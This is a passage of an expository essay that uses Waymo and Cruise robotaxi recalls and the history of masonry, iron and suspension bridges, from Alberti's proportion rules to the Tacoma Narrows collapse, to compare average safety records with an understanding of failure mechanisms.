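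Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one. The repair was never tested on the road, because Cruise did not resume its driverless taxi service and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. Even if the service had resumed, the fleet would have had to drive at least 30 million miles without a repeat to show, by the 3/p rule, that the repair had reduced the rate. For a fault this rare, engineers have to rely on replaying the event in simulation and on knowing why it happened.

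### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. The company's average safety record around pedestrians did not reveal the problem. When Waymo announced a recall that December, it still cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

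Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this problem before. The fault came from combining it with the new predictions, much as with Zittrain's two booksellers.

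Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of buses passed. Media reports separately prompted the federal investigation that opened on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Austin school district then searched its bus-camera footage. Its bus drivers had not reported any violations, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A district without cameras might therefore have found nothing.

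Waymo sent a correction to 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving when children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

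Those five violations do not prove that the correction failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That was five more in roughly five weeks of school, excluding the holidays. At the old rate the district would have expected seven or eight, with about a 24% chance of five or fewer. The district therefore could not tell from its count whether the update had helped, only that cars were still illegally passing school buses after it.

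One of the January cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then sent a remote employee in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A better rule about when to stay stopped would not have prevented this, because the car acted on the employee's wrong answer.

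In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the update had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The rate may still have fallen, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, and NHTSA then had almost a year to collect later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the…* (2026). To determine whether the rate fell, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars meet stopped buses, a number it had requested from Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

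### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and disabled traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the lights were out, blocking traffic in some places, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes did not indicate this risk. A stationary car affects the figure only if something hits it, so a fleet could bring a city's traffic to a standstill without worsening its own crash record.

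Waymo explained the cause within days. Its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first sends a request for a remote employee to confirm what it has detected. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests arrived together that the staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars.

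An example with invented numbers shows why fleet size matters. Suppose 1,000 cars share 50 remote employees, who each take half a minute to answer a question, so together they can answer 100 a minute. On a normal day each car sends one question an hour, so about 17 arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. In a power cut, each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. The staff can then keep only 500 cars moving, so the other 500 are standing still at any given moment. If the fleet doubles and the staff does not, still only 500 cars can move at once, and the other 1,500 have to wait.

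Waymo updated its cars to receive information about power cuts, so that they need less help to pass dark traffic signals. It can test the update at individual dark junctions, but only another large outage would show whether it works across the whole fleet.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars first entered closed freeway lanes in spring 2026. The 82% figure does not cover freeways, so it was not evidence of how the cars would behave there. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car drove past closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced some precautions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where crews were working. Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days, as one would expect if the cars shared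 a weakness and met the same closures.

Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars. Its update improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also arranged for more remote help and better information about planned closures. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

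The repair did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, when three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department pointed out that the new incidents had followed restrictions and corrections made after the May incidents. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that Waymo had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated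 the cars' performance.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, apparently covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways while it worked on a repair. The second concerned junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for this second problem on 6 November, before filing the recall.

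Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted the June recall as Waymo's sixth, which makes the November pair at least the seventh and eighth. A recall in May concerned flooding: on faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo first limited driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it developed a full repair, according to NHTSA's acknowledgment of the recall.

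### How much the engineers had to understand

Keeping cars off flooded roads and freeways takes the least understanding. Engineers only need to know where the failures happen so they can exclude those places from the operating domain. The service then covers fewer places, and the method fails if the danger can appear anywhere.

Predicting the backlog during the power cut required knowledge of the whole operation, including how many questions the cars send and how quickly people answer them. An engineer could have done it from the size of the fleet and the number of staff, without looking inside a neural network, but not from the crash record.

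A rule for one situation was enough to fix the August fault with school buses. The update stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way for a bus over staying still. The engineers could find the cause within weeks because the software produces intermediate results that people can read, such as whether the car is blocking another vehicle. They understood how the parts of the program interacted without having to explain what any individual weight did. This understanding is modest, but it meets the definition used here because it let them predict that the same car would behave differently once the priorities changed.

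Construction zones are harder because a rule that ranks closed lanes above other hazards has no effect if the software does not recognise that a lane is closed. Training a network on more pictures of cones and signs will probably improve its record on similar layouts. But to predict which new layout it will miss, engineers need to know what it uses to identify a closure, such as the spacing of the cones, a flashing arrow or the presence of workers. The return of the problem in October fits this explanation, but Waymo has not published a detailed cause for the autumn incidents, and a different fault may have been responsible.

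The Cruise crash and the hidden police officer raise a similar question about whether the software's representation of the scene still includes a person a second after they disappear from view. Engineers can sometimes avoid answering it by adopting a cautious rule, such as that a car must not move after any collision it cannot fully account for. That rule would probably have prevented the car from dragging the woman in San Francisco. It would also leave more cars stopped in traffic after minor bumps, which is why Cruise's software moved cars off the road after a collision.

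NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each school bus incident and a short explanation of the decision behind it. Where the video was not enough to explain the behaviour, the agency also asked for displays of what the system had perceived and planned. It also asked for the "failure mechanism(s)". A count of incidents would not have provided this information.

### The case for judging by the average

A defender of driverless cars can reply that these incidents get attention because people can see them. Waymo's cars appear to have prevented 841 injury crashes, but the people who escaped injury do not know it. Even a visible incident may be less serious than the one a human driver would have caused. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies opened investigations. The company said its car had braked from 17 miles per hour to below 6 before the impact,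 and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14.

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Of the six vehicles that illegally passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, five had human drivers, and four of those five passed while the Waymo was standing still. No authority can send those five drivers an update or ask them for a record of why they drove on, and every new generation of drivers has to learn to stop for buses. Waymo corrected more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks in November 2025, and nearly 4,000 in about the same length of time the following June. If a repair works, no car in the fleet should make that particular mistake again.

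This is an advantage, but the same process delivered the faulty release in August. Operators can reduce the danger by updating a few cars first, which works well for frequent faults but poorly for rare ones. If 5% of Waymo's cars in Austin had tried the August release for two weeks, and violations had come at the district's rate of 1.5 a week for the whole fleet, there would have been an 86% chance of seeing no violations. Correcting a fleet at once also depends on finding the right cause, as the second round of freeway incidents shows.

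### Near misses and overall safety

Case reports can show that a particular failure exists, but not whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers, because they include no reliable count of the occasions on which nothing went wrong and the number of reports depends on who is looking. An average may hide a particular failure even when it is correct. Suppose that all 24 bus violations in Austin and all 24 freeway entries of 2026 had ended in injury crashes. Adding those 48 to the 183 in Waymo's record would still leave its rate 77% below the human benchmark, but most people would want someone to fix a fault that sends cars towards schoolchildren or road crews.

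The absence of injuries is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Waymo reported no collisions in the autumn's 11 closed-lane incidents, but at the 95% level that record is consistent with a collision risk of up to 24% per entry. The true bound is higher because three of the cars entered the same closure and were not independent trials. A regulator who relied on crash data to settle the question would have to wait for collisions, which could injure construction workers.

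California will lift its restriction once Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo will have to rely largely on simulation, closed-course trials and an explanation of why its cars mistook a closed lane for an open one, because the order forbids testing on the state's freeways as well as carrying passengers there. It could drive elsewhere, but a period without incidents would be weak evidence, because the incidents listed in the latest recall began more than three months after the cars had returned to the freeways with the previous repair.

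## Bridges built before structural theory

Masons built the old stone bridges using rules of proportion, and some of their arches still carry traffic. The Cambridge engineer Jacques Heyman writes in *Why ancient cathedrals stand up* that builders found these rules by trial and error, and that part of a builder's manual from about 600 BC survives in the Book of Ezekiel.

### Rules of proportion

In his 1452 treatise *Della architettura*, the Italian architect Leon Battista Alberti gave rules for stone bridges. A pier should be a quarter as thick as the bridge is high. An arch should span four to six times the thickness of the pier, and no stone in it should be thinner than a tenth of the span. An arch spanning 20 metres therefore needs stones at least 2 metres thick and piers between 3.3 and 5 metres thick. If the bridge is 16 metres high, the first rule makes the piers 4 metres thick. To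 build a bridge twice as large, a builder doubled every dimension.

Church builders had similar rules for buttresses, the masses of masonry that resist the outward push of a vault. Huerta (2006), in *Galileo was Wrong*, describes one that a mason could apply with a cord. The mason divided the curve of the arch into three equal parts, drew a line from the first division down to the foot of the arch, and continued it for the same distance beyond. The end of the line marked the outer face of the buttress. On a semicircular arch of span s, the first division lies 60 degrees round the curve, so its horizontal distance from the foot is

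(s/2) × (1 − cos 60°) = s/4,

and the buttress is a quarter as deep as the span. A pointed arch pushes outwards less, and the same construction gives it a slightly thinner buttress.

Neither the strength of the stone nor the absolute size of the building enters into any of these rules.

### Why a stable arch stays stable when enlarged

The two halves of an arch hold each other up by pressing together at the top with a horizontal force H. Down each side, every stone adds its weight to this force and tilts it closer to the vertical. Below stones with a combined weight W, the force slopes downwards at W/H. The line of thrust connects the points where the force crosses the joints between stones, so it shows the load's path to the ground.

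Masonry withstands squeezing well but pulls apart easily, so the line of thrust, the path the compressive force takes through the arch, must stay inside the stone. Where the line reaches the edge, the joint opens and acts as a hinge. An arch with three hinges still stands, which is why many cracked old bridges are safe. A fourth hinge usually lets the arch fold and collapse.

Suppose a builder enlarges a stable arch k times in every dimension. The weight of each stone and the force H both grow by a factor of k³, so W/H is unchanged at every joint. The line of thrust keeps its shape and position within the stones, so the larger arch is as stable as the smaller one.

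The line of thrust only just fits inside a semicircular arch when the ring's thickness is about 1/18 of the span. Alberti's thickness of one tenth of the span is about 1.8 times this minimum, close to the factor of 2 that engineers usually apply to arches.

This argument assumes that the stone won't crush, which Heyman explains is usually reasonable because the stresses are low. Builders could in theory stack medium sandstone 2 kilometres high before the bottom crushed under the weight, whereas the vault of the tallest Gothic cathedral, at Beauvais, is 48 metres high. Even the piers that carry a cathedral tower are loaded on average to less than a tenth of the stone's crushing strength, and flying buttresses to about a hundredth.

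Huerta's example of an arch spanning 18 metres shows how little a strength calculation would help. The thinnest ring that can stand is about 1 metre thick. Adding 80 millimetres would be enough to keep the stress at a fifth of the crushing strength, but the arch would still be close to collapse, because a small movement or extra load could push the line of thrust outside the stone. Doubling the thickness to 2 metres makes the shape safe.

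In 1966 Heyman turned this reasoning into a general method. It assumes that the stone never crushes, the joints have no tensile strength and the stones never slide. Under these assumptions, a structure will stand if an engineer can find any line of thrust that balances the loads and stays inside the masonry, even if the forces actually follow a different line. The assumptions are not always true. *Thrust layouts in masonry gravity structures* cites a flying buttress that failed by sliding, and notes that the method also ignores crushing at the hinges. A reappraisal of Heyman's article, also called *The Stone Skeleton*, concludes that the method remains valuable but must be used with care.

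### Galileo's argument about size

Galileo criticized design by proportion in his *Two New Sciences* (1638). He argued that a structure's weight grows with the cube of its size but the strength of its parts grows only with the square, so a large machine is weaker for its size than a small one of the same shape.

A beam that carries only its own weight shows the effect. If a carpenter doubles its length, width and depth, it weighs eight times as much. The weight also acts over twice the length, so its bending effect is 16 times as great. The beam's resistance to bending is proportional to the area of its cross-section multiplied by its depth, so it becomes 4 × 2 = 8 times as great. The stress therefore doubles. A beam that needed a fifth of its strength to hold itself up will need two fifths after one doubling and four fifths after two, and it will break at the third. To double the length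 without raising the stress, the carpenter has to make the beam four times as deep.

Doubling the size of an arch also doubles the stress in it. Huerta argues that Galileo was right about this but wrong to conclude that it limited the size of "palaces or temples", because the stress in masonry starts so far below its crushing strength. The domes of San Biagio in Montepulciano and St Peter's in Rome have nearly the same proportions, though the first spans 14 metres and the second 42. The stress in the main piers of St Peter's averages 1.7 newtons per square millimetre, while a medium sandstone crushes at about 20.

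In a solid beam whose depth is a twentieth of its span L, the greatest stress from its own weight is 15γL, where γ is the weight of a cubic metre of the material. In a semicircular arch of the same span and twice the minimum thickness, it is about 1.6γL by Huerta's formula. The beam is under nearly ten times the stress, and half its depth is in tension. If medium sandstone is a tenth as strong in tension as in compression, a beam made of it would break under its own weight at a span of about 7 metres. An arch of the same stone could span nearly 130 metres with the greatest stress at a fifth of the crushing strength.

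Wrought iron is strong in tension, so an iron girder can span much further than a stone beam. But iron is expensive, so engineers make girders slender and load them to a large fraction of their strength. This leaves much less spare strength when someone enlarges the design.

Traffic endangers small arch bridges more than large ones. A 10-tonne wagon crossing an 80-tonne arch adds an eighth to the load and can shift the line of thrust considerably. An arch twice the size weighs 640 tonnes, so the same wagon adds only a sixty-fourth. Huerta (2018), in *Arch bridge design in eighteenth-century France*, therefore judges the old proportional rules essentially correct for buildings but unsuitable for bridges under heavy traffic. A French rule from 1717 allowed for the effect of traffic but required too much stone. The engineer Jean-Rodolphe Perronet produced a better rule in 1748 and justified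 it by comparison with more than 200 existing bridges.

### Hooke, Coulomb and Navier

In 1675 the English scientist Robert Hooke observed that an arch stands in the shape of a hanging chain turned upside down. A chain can only pull and a masonry arch can only push, but the forces in both balance along the same curve. A designer could hang weights from a cord in proportion to the weights of the stones, trace the curve, and check whether it would fit upside down inside a proposed arch. This let designers test a new shape before anyone cut a stone, which they could not do with rules based on old shapes.

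Hooke helped Christopher Wren with St Paul's Cathedral in London, begun in the same year. Earlier domes rested on vertical walls, but Wren leaned the supporting masonry inwards to follow Hooke's curve, so that the thrust would pass through the stone.

Masons had found easier ways to get a similar result. An arch in the exact shape of a hanging chain needs a different template for every stone along each side. Gothic builders instead used arcs of circles and added weight where it would bring the line of thrust back inside the masonry. At the cathedral of Palma de Mallorca, they piled pyramids of stone on top of the vaults to steady unusually slender columns. Huerta calculates that filling the lower shoulders of a semicircular vault with good rubble lets builders make the vault a quarter as thick without losing stability, and saves 40% of the masonry in the vault and buttresses together. Some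 of the masons' knowledge was therefore closer to understanding than to a record of what had stood, even though nobody had expressed it mathematically.

The first theory of beams overstated their strength threefold. Galileo assumed that a beam fixed in a wall breaks by turning about its lower edge, with the whole cross-section in tension. For a beam of width b and depth d, made of material that breaks at a tensile stress σ, this gives a resistance of σbd²/2. In fact the lower part is in compression, and the standard theory of bending gives σbd²/6. Galileo's formula did correctly describe how strength changes with size. The French engineer Charles-Augustin Coulomb gave a complete account of bending in 1773, but Galileo's error remained in some handbooks until after 1800. With the correct formula, a designer could test a small sample of timber and calculate how deep a beam needed to be, without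 an existing beam to copy. Coulomb also worked out the limits of the thrust an arch can exert, so a builder could calculate how heavy an abutment, the support at the end of a bridge, needed to be.

Claude-Louis Navier's lectures of 1826 set out a procedure for analyzing whole structures. The engineer calculates the internal forces from the balance of the loads, the stiffness of the material and the requirement that the deformed parts still fit together, then compares the resulting stresses with measured strengths. Engineers could now size each part of an iron frame for its own load, and use less metal where the stress was low, even when nobody had built a similar frame.

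The same procedure can mislead when applied to old masonry, because even a correct theory of strength is a poor guide to stability. Taking weight off a vault lowers every calculated stress but may move the line of thrust outside the stone and bring the vault down. The medieval Devil's Bridge at Martorell in Spain has a small tower at its crown that helps hold the thin arch in shape, and Huerta warns that removing the tower during repairs could be dangerous.

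### Perronet's slender piers

French bridge builders before Perronet followed a "rule of the fifth", which made each pier at least a fifth as thick as the span of the arch it supported. According to Förstel's *Perronet et la Seine* (2010), Perronet found while finishing a bridge at Mantes in the 1760s that the rule did not guarantee a sound span, and gave it up. At Neuilly, just outside Paris, he set arches of 39 metres on piers 4.22 metres thick, about a ninth of the span. His design for Nemours, which others built after his death, has 2.28-metre piers for 16.25-metre arches, about a seventh of the span, according to the engineering database Structurae.

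| Practice | Pier thickness as a share of the span | Pier for a 39-metre arch |
|---|---|---|
| Roman bridges | about 1/2 | 19.5 m |
| Alberti's rule | 1/6 to 1/4 | 6.5 to 9.8 m |
| Rule of the fifth | at least 1/5 | 7.8 m |
| Perronet at Nemours | 1/7 | 5.5 m |
| Perronet at Neuilly | 1/9 | 4.2 m |

The four piers at Neuilly were each 46% thinner than the rule of the fifth required, which left about 14 metres more of the river open to water and boats.

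Perronet could do this because he treated the bridge as a single structure. On an older bridge, each thick pier could resist the push of the arch beside it, so masons could build one arch at a time. At Neuilly, neighbouring arches pushed against each other across the thin piers, and the thrust passed along the bridge to the abutments. The builders therefore had to complete all the arches before removing the supporting timber frames, and then remove the frames together. The design was also less safe, because if one arch fell, its neighbours would push against piers too thin to resist them.

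Perronet drew on both theory and experience when he proposed a flat arch of nearly 49 metres at Melun. He admitted that he knew of no precedent for its flatness, and appealed to the principle of mechanics that a builder can oppose any thrust with a greater resistance. He also tested samples of stone and cited long arches that had stood for centuries. The available theory of thrust was incorrect, though it erred on the safe side. Huerta (2015), in *Designing by "Expérience"*, describes how the engineer François-Michel Lecreulx tested models of an abutment in 1774 for the flat-arched bridge at Fouchard. The tests showed a serious danger that the upper part would slide under the thrust. Builders then made the abutments much larger than originally designed, which used up some of the stone saved in the piers.

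Perronet and his followers designed about 20 such bridges, and engineers abandoned the type after some 30 years. The bridges were expensive because they needed large, accurately cut stones, and Perronet put strength before economy. So they show that knowing the thrust allowed much thinner piers, but not that it made the whole bridge cheaper. Neuilly stood for 170 years until a larger bridge replaced it in 1942, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Jean-Rodolphe Perronet* (2016).

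### The bridges that fell

The old bridges people can see today are only the ones that survived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that masons built 60 sound bridges and 40 unsound ones, and that each century destroyed 10% of the remaining sound bridges and 60% of the remaining unsound ones. After five centuries, about 35 sound bridges would be left and probably no unsound ones. A visitor might wrongly conclude that the masons almost never built a bad bridge.

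In 1746 William Edwards, a minister and self-taught builder, contracted to build a bridge at Pontypridd in Wales for £500 that would last seven years. He needed four attempts and spent more than £1,153, according to the *Dictionary of Welsh Biography*. One earlier arch stood for about six weeks before its crown burst upwards. RCT Our Heritage's *The History of the Old Bridge in Pontypridd* attributes the collapse to poor balance, with too much weight on the shoulders of the arch or too little at the top, although a magazine of the time reported that floods had carried it away. Edwards finally cut three round holes through the masonry on each side to lighten the shoulders. Perronet cited the resulting bridge as a precedent. It still stands, so a count of surviving bridges would include it but miss Edwards's failed attempts.

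Floods and drifting ice broke the old bridges at Melun many times, and the town patched them until it rebuilt both in the 1830s. Ice also destroyed several spans of the timber bridge at Neuilly in January 1768, which is why Perronet got the commission to replace it. Among churches, the best-known failure is the thirteenth-century collapse at Beauvais. Henry Petroski, an engineer who studied failures, wrote in 2006 for the American Institute of Steel Construction that the collapse followed a series of increasingly daring cathedrals, each encouraged by the success of the last.

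Such accounts do not give the number of bridges that masons built, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Especially little is known about the condition of the foundations. The Université Gustave Eiffel notes that engineers have collected little information about defects in France's many old structures on timber piles, and that only traces remain of the foundations of Roman structures of this kind.

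A masonry arch carries mostly its own weight, so removing the timber frame tests it almost fully. If the shape is badly wrong, the builders soon find out, as Edwards did, and can change it. This quick, repeated feedback makes it plausible that trial and error produced sound proportions, even though most failures went unrecorded. The method also depended on the fact that a stable shape remains stable at a larger size, which the masons could not have proved.

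Floods, ice and decaying foundations provide no such early test. Perronet's list of precedents included the bridge at Vieille-Brioude in central France, whose 54-metre arch stood from 1454 until it collapsed in 1822. In 1978 five arches of the Pont Wilson at Tours, an eighteenth-century stone bridge, fell into the Loire. *Fondations de ponts en site aquatique en état précaire* (Corté, Blondeau and colleagues, 1980) then gave guidance on monitoring and strengthening the foundations of bridges still standing.

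## Bridge collapses when proven designs were enlarged

Masons could enlarge a sound arch because the stress in the stone stayed far below its strength. Iron and steel bridges had much less strength to spare. Several times between 1847 and 1971, engineers lengthened or lightened a type of bridge with a good record until one fell.

In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker offered an explanation in *Structural accidents and their causes*. According to the forensic engineer Sean Brady, they examined 143 accidents and found that a group of famous ones had a similar history. In the early bridges of each type, some effect had so little influence on strength or stability that designers could ignore it. As later designers built larger bridges of the same type, the effect grew until it brought one down. These designers had provided all the strength that accepted methods required, but their bridges failed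 because of "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour".

A steel strut shows how this can happen. A short strut crushes under too much load, and the load that crushes it depends on its cross-section, whatever its length. A long strut bows sideways and buckles, at a load of

P = π²EI / L²,

where L is its length, E the stiffness of the steel and I a measure of how well the cross-section resists bending. Suppose a strut crushes at 100 tonnes, and designers who know only about crushing load it to 50. If it is 2 metres long and would buckle at 400 tonnes, buckling is irrelevant. At 4 metres it would buckle at 100 tonnes and at 5 metres at 64, so every strut still stands. At 6 metres it buckles at 44 tonnes, under a load that the designers believed was half its strength. A thousand more successful struts of 5 metres would not have warned them.

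### The Dee, the Tay and Quebec

In the 1840s British railway engineers built short bridges from cast-iron beams seldom longer than about 30 feet. For longer spans they joined beams end to end and added wrought-iron ties as a precaution. Robert Stephenson used this design to carry a railway over the River Dee at Chester. Its spans were almost 100 feet, the longest of the type. In May 1847, just after workers had added gravel to the track bed, a girder broke under a train and five people died.

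The government's inspector had opposed this kind of girder but approved the bridge in 1846. In American Scientist (2004), the engineer Henry Petroski quotes a historian who says the inspector relied on "the number of apparently successful ones already built".

In Sibly and Walker's analysis, the beam twisted and buckled sideways. The ties that engineers had added for strength also squeezed and bent it, and a long beam is much easier to push sideways than a short one. But the cause remains disputed. The Open University's *Early disasters* emphasises the brittleness of cast iron, which designers had neglected. If the iron cracked because it was brittle, the length of the span mattered less than Sibly and Walker thought.

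The Tay Bridge at Dundee, Scotland, fits their thesis less well. It was the longest bridge in the world when it opened in 1878, but engineers had already built spans at least as long as any of its own. In a storm in December 1879, its highest girders fell into the river with a train, killing all of the about 75 people aboard. The designer, Thomas Bouch, had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that may have struck the bridge. Wind pressure rises with the square of the speed, so he had in effect allowed for a wind a little under half as fast.

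Wind affects tall, light iron piers far more than a low, heavy bridge. Engineers in France and the United States already allowed for about 50 pounds of wind pressure per square foot. The court of inquiry blamed weak cross-bracing and fastenings, and its president also called the bridge badly built and badly maintained. More recently, researchers enlarged photographs of the wreckage and found many broken lugs, which suggests that passing trains had shaken the structure loose and cracked the iron by fatigue. Poor construction and maintenance would endanger a bridge of any size.

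Bouch had been designing a suspension bridge over the Forth, near Edinburgh. After the disaster the railway gave that job to other engineers, who built a massive cantilever bridge, in which arms reach out from the piers to support the middle of each span. Its success made cantilevers the favoured type for heavy railways. For one such bridge, over the St Lawrence near Quebec, the consulting engineer Theodore Cooper recommended adding 200 feet to the planned span. The new span of 1,800 feet would have been about 5% longer than the Forth's. In August 1907 the unfinished bridge collapsed, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it.

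The compression members had buckled. In *A Computer Science Perspective of Bridge Design*, the bridge designer Gerard Fox told Spector and Gifford that the designers had underestimated the bridge's own weight and had not understood how such large members behave. Engineers had known the formula for buckling since the eighteenth century, but it describes a solid strut, and the members at Quebec were steel ribs held together by light lattice bars. Inspectors saw some of the members bending in the weeks before the collapse, but Cooper never visited the site, and the chief designer, who did, had no field experience. The replacement bridge, which has the same span but much heavier members, still stands.

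### How suspension bridges lost their stiffness

Wind destroyed several nineteenth-century suspension bridges, including one over the Ohio River at Wheeling, which opened in 1849 and collapsed in 1854. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied these failures. He protected his own bridges with heavy decks, deep trusses (frameworks of bars that stiffen the deck) and stay cables running diagonally from the towers. These features worked so well that later designers forgot what they were for. Over the next half century, as Petroski wrote for NASA (2013), designers dropped first the stays, then the trusses and finally the heavy decks.

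Suspension bridge designers had a theory to support them. Older calculations assumed that the cables kept their shape under traffic, so the trusses had to provide most of the stiffness. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan accounted for the cables' movement and found that the trusses needed to provide much less. Leon Moisseiff, an engineer working for New York City, translated Melan's work and applied this "deflection theory" to the Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909.

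A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that uneven traffic pushes one half of the deck down and lets the other half rise, so that the deck bends into an S. The load per foot needed to produce each foot of movement is about

k = EI(2π/L)⁴ + π²w/(2f),

where L is the span, EI the bending stiffness of the trusses, w the bridge's weight per foot and f the sag of the cables. The first term is the resistance of the trusses. The second is the resistance of the cables, which a heavy deck pulls tight. If an engineer doubles the span and the sag but keeps the same trusses and weight per foot, the trusses' contribution falls to a sixteenth and the cables' only to a half. On a long enough bridge, deep trusses look like a waste of money.

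This reasoning was sound for static loads. The George Washington Bridge in New York opened in 1931 with a span of 3,500 feet, nearly twice the previous record, and no stiffening trusses. Its deck weighed 31,000 pounds per foot.

Clark Eldridge, an engineer for the state of Washington, planned a bridge over the Tacoma Narrows with trusses 25 feet deep, at a cost of $11 million. The federal agency that was to help pay for it thought this too expensive. The state then hired Moisseiff, who replaced the trusses with solid steel girders 8 feet deep and brought the price below $7 million. Moisseiff also flattened the cables, reducing f in the formula and making them stiffer. But the deck was only 39 feet wide between the girders, and it weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, under a fifth of the George Washington Bridge's weight per foot.

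| Bridge | Main span (feet) | Depth of trusses or girders (feet) | Span ÷ depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamsburg, 1903 | 1,600 | 40 | 40 |
| Golden Gate, 1937 | 4,200 | 25 | 168 |
| Bronx–Whitestone, 1939 | 2,300 | 11 | 209 |
| Tacoma Narrows, Eldridge's plan | 2,600 | 25 | 104 |
| Tacoma Narrows, as built in 1940 | 2,800 | 8 | 350 |
| Tacoma Narrows, replacement of 1950 | 2,800 | 33 | 85 |

*Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* (Griggs, 2022) quotes the three engineers who reviewed Moisseiff's design for the state. They had not had time to check the stresses but had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff". They argued from deflection theory that the only limit on a narrow deck was how far the wind could blow it sideways before drivers became uncomfortable or afraid. They thought the span could safely be longer. Another reviewer, who admitted to being unqualified to check a long suspension bridge,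 recommended considering a wider deck, but the state kept Moisseiff's dimensions.

The deck began to rise and fall in waves during construction and kept doing so after the bridge opened in July 1940. Drivers came for the thrill of seeing the car ahead disappear behind a hump in the road. Moisseiff told the state that two of his other recent bridges moved in the same way, though less. According to a newspaper, Eldridge said the centre of the span was designed to rise and fall 10 feet or more with the temperature, so a four-foot bounce could do no harm. Investigators found no structural damage from the bouncing, but four months of it was no evidence about what would happen if the deck began to twist.

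### Why the deck twisted

On the morning of 7 November 1940 the wind reached 42 miles per hour. The deck was moving up and down 38 times a minute. Shortly after ten, a band that held the north cable to the deck at mid-span slipped, and the deck began to twist 12 times a minute, until the road was tilting as much as 45 degrees each way. About an hour later most of the main span fell into the water. The three people who had been on it had crawled to safety, and the only death was a dog left in a car.

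Teachers have often shown the film of the collapse as an example of resonance. In resonance an outside force has a regular rhythm of its own, and the rhythm happens to match the rate at which the structure naturally swings. A steady wind has no such rhythm. Air does break into whirls, or vortices, behind a blunt object, and for a deck of this shape the number per second is about

n = 0.11U/D,

where U is the wind speed and D the depth of the girders. At 42 miles per hour, or 62 feet per second, and a depth of 8 feet, this gives about 51 a minute, roughly four times the rate of the twisting. The vortices may have caused the earlier vertical waves, but their rhythm did not match the twist.

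The timing came from the deck's own movement. As the deck twisted, it changed the flow of air around it, and the altered flow pushed it further in the direction in which it was already turning. If θ is the angle of twist, θ′ the speed of twisting and θ″ its acceleration, then for small movements

Jθ″ + (c − a)θ′ + Kθ = 0,

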